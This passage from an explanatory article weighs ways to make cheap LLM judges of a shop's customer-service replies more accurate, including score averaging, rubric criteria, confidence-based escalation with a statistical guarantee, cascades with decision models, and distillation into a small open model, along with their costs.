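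Averaging may help the shop less than it helped here. A single GPT-5.4 score left ties on 20.4% of examples, and each tie counted as an error. Averaging eight scores cut the ties to 4.5%, a bigger change than the gain in accuracy, so much of the benefit probably came from breaking ties. That benefit wouldn't carry over to pass-or-fail verdicts on single replies, which can't tie. When Yang and colleagues had a small Qwen model judge pairs of answers, the majority of five votes was only 1.9 points more accurate than a single vote.

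The criteria are easier to recommend because they cost almost nothing. Most of their benefit for a single GPT-5.4 score came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3 points. However, the operator has to know what type of item the judge is scoring. The shop could add one sentence about its refund policy whenever a reply mentions a refund.

The choice of cheap model mattered as much as the techniques. Haiku 4.5 was right 84.8% of the time when its score was an average of eight, without criteria, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4-mini at nearly the same cost. Lail and Markham switched off the models' built-in reasoning throughout, and reasoning might provide some of the same benefit as averaging.

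### Escalation with a guarantee

For language-model judges, escalation with a formal guarantee goes back to Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*. The operator chooses how often the judge must agree with people, for example 90% of the time. The method then finds how confident the judge has to be before the operator accepts its verdict. For a threshold *λ*, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence of at least *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*

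where *α* is the acceptable rate of disagreement, here 10%. The guarantee can fail if the labelled items happen to be unrepresentative, but the chance of that is at most *δ*, which the operator also chooses. The method sets the threshold as follows:

1. People label a few hundred items. The main experiment used 500.
2. Starting with a very high threshold, the software counts how often the judge disagrees with people on items above it.
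3. It calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
4. If the limit is no higher than *α*, it lowers the threshold and repeats the test. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

Suppose 100 labelled items are above the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 4 of them. With *δ* at 10%, the upper limit is about 8%, so the threshold passes. With 7 disagreements, the limit would be more than 11%, and the threshold would fail. Testing many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the software tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure.

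The guarantee works with almost any measure of confidence, but with a poor one the judge would have to leave many items undecided. Jung and colleagues found that models' ordinary confidence scores were much too high. They instead prompted each model five times, each time with examples labelled by a different person, and measured how much the five results agreed. This takes five judgments per item instead of one, but for GPT-4-turbo it cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095 on one dataset.

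In a cascade, the cheapest model judges each item first, and any item on which its confidence falls below a threshold goes to the next model. If the last model isn't confident enough, the item gets no verdict. Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the 10% failure rate allowed by the chosen *δ*. The two cheaper models gave 56.5% of the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it judged every pair by itself.

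These models are now old, but the method's main drawback would remain, which is that it leaves some cases undecided. The cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the pairs. At that rate, the shop would have 44,000 undecided replies a day, far too many for people to judge. It could accept the stronger model's verdicts on them, but the guarantee wouldn't cover those verdicts.

The guarantee also covers only items like the labelled ones, so it may no longer hold if the traffic changes. It applies to average performance, so the judge could meet the target overall and still do badly on refunds. If the labels come from the auditor, it guarantees only agreement with the auditor.

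### Escalation saves more than it improves

Newer models have not made cascades much more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two cheap decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The comparison used 5,003 judgments from nine sets of human-labelled items, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies and learners' essays.

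Jev judged everything for about 6 cents. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much, but were significantly more accurate than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in another 4.

The researchers then used the recorded verdicts to simulate cascades, which kept the decision model's verdict when its confidence was above a threshold and used a language model's verdict otherwise. They chose each threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best cascade that started with Jev was 1.5 points more accurate than the best single judge, but the cascade was less accurate on six of the nine sets. Even when they chose and tested thresholds on the same items, the largest gain in any condition with these lower-priced language models was 2.7 points.

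The overlap in errors that limits an audit also explains this result. A cascade can beat the stronger model only on items where the cheap judge is confident and right and the stronger model is wrong. With Jev first, the best cascades had at most 14 such items in each of the seven sets that used graded scales. Even with more expensive language models, no cascade scored more than 1.7 points above the best single judge from either price tier.

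The savings were much larger. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best language model for less than half its cost. The cascade needed 6.6% of the cost on the chemistry answers but 99.8% on the essays, where Jev was often wrong and its confidence did not predict its errors. Before paying for escalation, an operator should therefore check on labelled items that the cheap judge makes more errors when its confidence is low.

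A decision model could also replace the shop's cheap judge. At Jev's price of $0.042 per million input tokens, judging 100,000 replies of 600 tokens each would cost $2.52 a day. But a decision model gives no reasons for its verdicts, so the shop's staff would find it harder to see why it disagreed with the auditor and what to change.

### Training a small model on recorded verdicts

Another option is distillation, training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that finds carers for home-care shifts. GPT-5.4-nano decides whether the agency should contact each carer about a shift, which can mean 1,000 decisions for one shift. Wang used 11,621 recorded decisions to train Qwen3-8B, an open model that an operator can run on its own hardware.

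On new cases, the trained model gave the recorded answer 91.3% of the time. When GPT-5.4-nano ran again on a sample of its own old prompts, it repeated its answer only 72.7% of the time. A professional scheduler then labelled 192 cases without knowing which model had given which answer. After Wang weighted the results to represent all 880 test cases, they were:

| | GPT-5.4-nano | Trained Qwen3-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
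|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 88.8% | 70.5% |
| Wrongly approved, of carers the scheduler rejected | 19.9% | 27.3% | – |
| Wrongly rejected, of carers the scheduler approved | 9.8% | 2.4% | – |
| Typical response time | 7.1 s | 2.9 s | 14.9 s |
| Cost per 1,000 decisions | $1.90–$7.70 | $0.19–$0.38 | – |

The trained model may have become more accurate than its teacher because training on thousands of decisions averaged out some of GPT-5.4-nano's inconsistency. The trained model also approved more carers whom the scheduler would have rejected. Wang had removed recorded rejections that didn't cite a firm conflict, which could have made the model more lenient. An operator that trains on an auditor's verdicts should check for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections against human labels.

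The evidence comes from one scheduler and one task, and the trained model was not yet handling live decisions. GPT-5.4-nano is itself a small, inexpensive model, so the study doesn't show what a cheap judge would learn from a much stronger one. Model size was also a limit, as a trained 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 failed to give a usable answer in 12% of cases.

The auditor's labels would cost the shop only about $18 for 11,600 verdicts. Savings on running costs are less certain, since the shop's current judge already costs about $0.20 per 1,000 verdicts. That is near the bottom of Wang's range for the trained model, although Wang's prompts may have been much longer than the shop's. Wang also assumes that the hardware is always busy.

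Distillation works best once the rules have stopped changing. In an early version of the scheduling system, a one-line edit to the prompt raised the number of carers approved from 2 to 40 out of 49. An operator can test and reverse such an edit within minutes, whereas a trained model would need new data and another round of training. Distillation is also becoming harder for operators that rely on closed models. According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, the company is closing its service for training custom versions of its models and no longer accepts new users. A new operator would have to train an open model or find another provider.

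### What the shop could buy for the same money

The shop's 5% audit, with its human checks and monthly correction, costs about $15 a day more than the cheap judge alone. In the earlier example, one correction raised accuracy from 85% to 88%, which means 3,000 fewer errors a day.

For about the same money, the shop could escalate the 10,000 replies where the cheap judge is least confident. The stronger model would disagree on 4,000 of them. If it were right in five out of six disagreements, as it is overall, it would fix about 3,300 errors and introduce about 700, leaving about 2,700 fewer errors. Because the figures are invented and the results are close, they don't show which option is better, but the two suit different problems. Escalation works from the first day and fixes errors before anyone acts on the verdict. A correction takes longer to start working, but it can fix the cheap judge's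 confident errors, and it keeps working if the shop later audits less.

Repeated verdicts would be cheaper still. With GPT-6 Luna, getting five verdicts from one request would raise the daily cost from $7.50 to $13.50, provided the company charges for the input only once. If the shop saw the same 1.9-point gain as Yang and colleagues, it would make 1,900 fewer errors. This option makes sense when the cheap judge's verdicts often change between runs, but it won't fix errors caused by a rule missing from the rubric.

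Using the stronger model on everything would cost another $121 a day and leave 7,000 daily errors, 5,000 fewer than the corrected cheap judge. That is about 2.4 cents for each error avoided, or around 14 cents with GPT-6 Luna and Astra. Wrongly promising a refund on a pair of shoes costs far more than either, so the shop should consider the stronger model before building an elaborate audit around the cheap one. The cheap judge is a better choice if most errors do little harm, if customers can't wait for a slower model, or if the volume is so high that the price difference matters most.

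These options can be combined. The shop should start by writing clear criteria and comparing several cheap models, since both steps cost little and may make the rest unnecessary. It can also afford to keep a small random audit, whatever it chooses next. At Li's prices, re-judging 1% of replies costs $1.56 a day, and people could check some of those verdicts to see whether escalation, repeated verdicts or a trained model still works as well as it did in testing.
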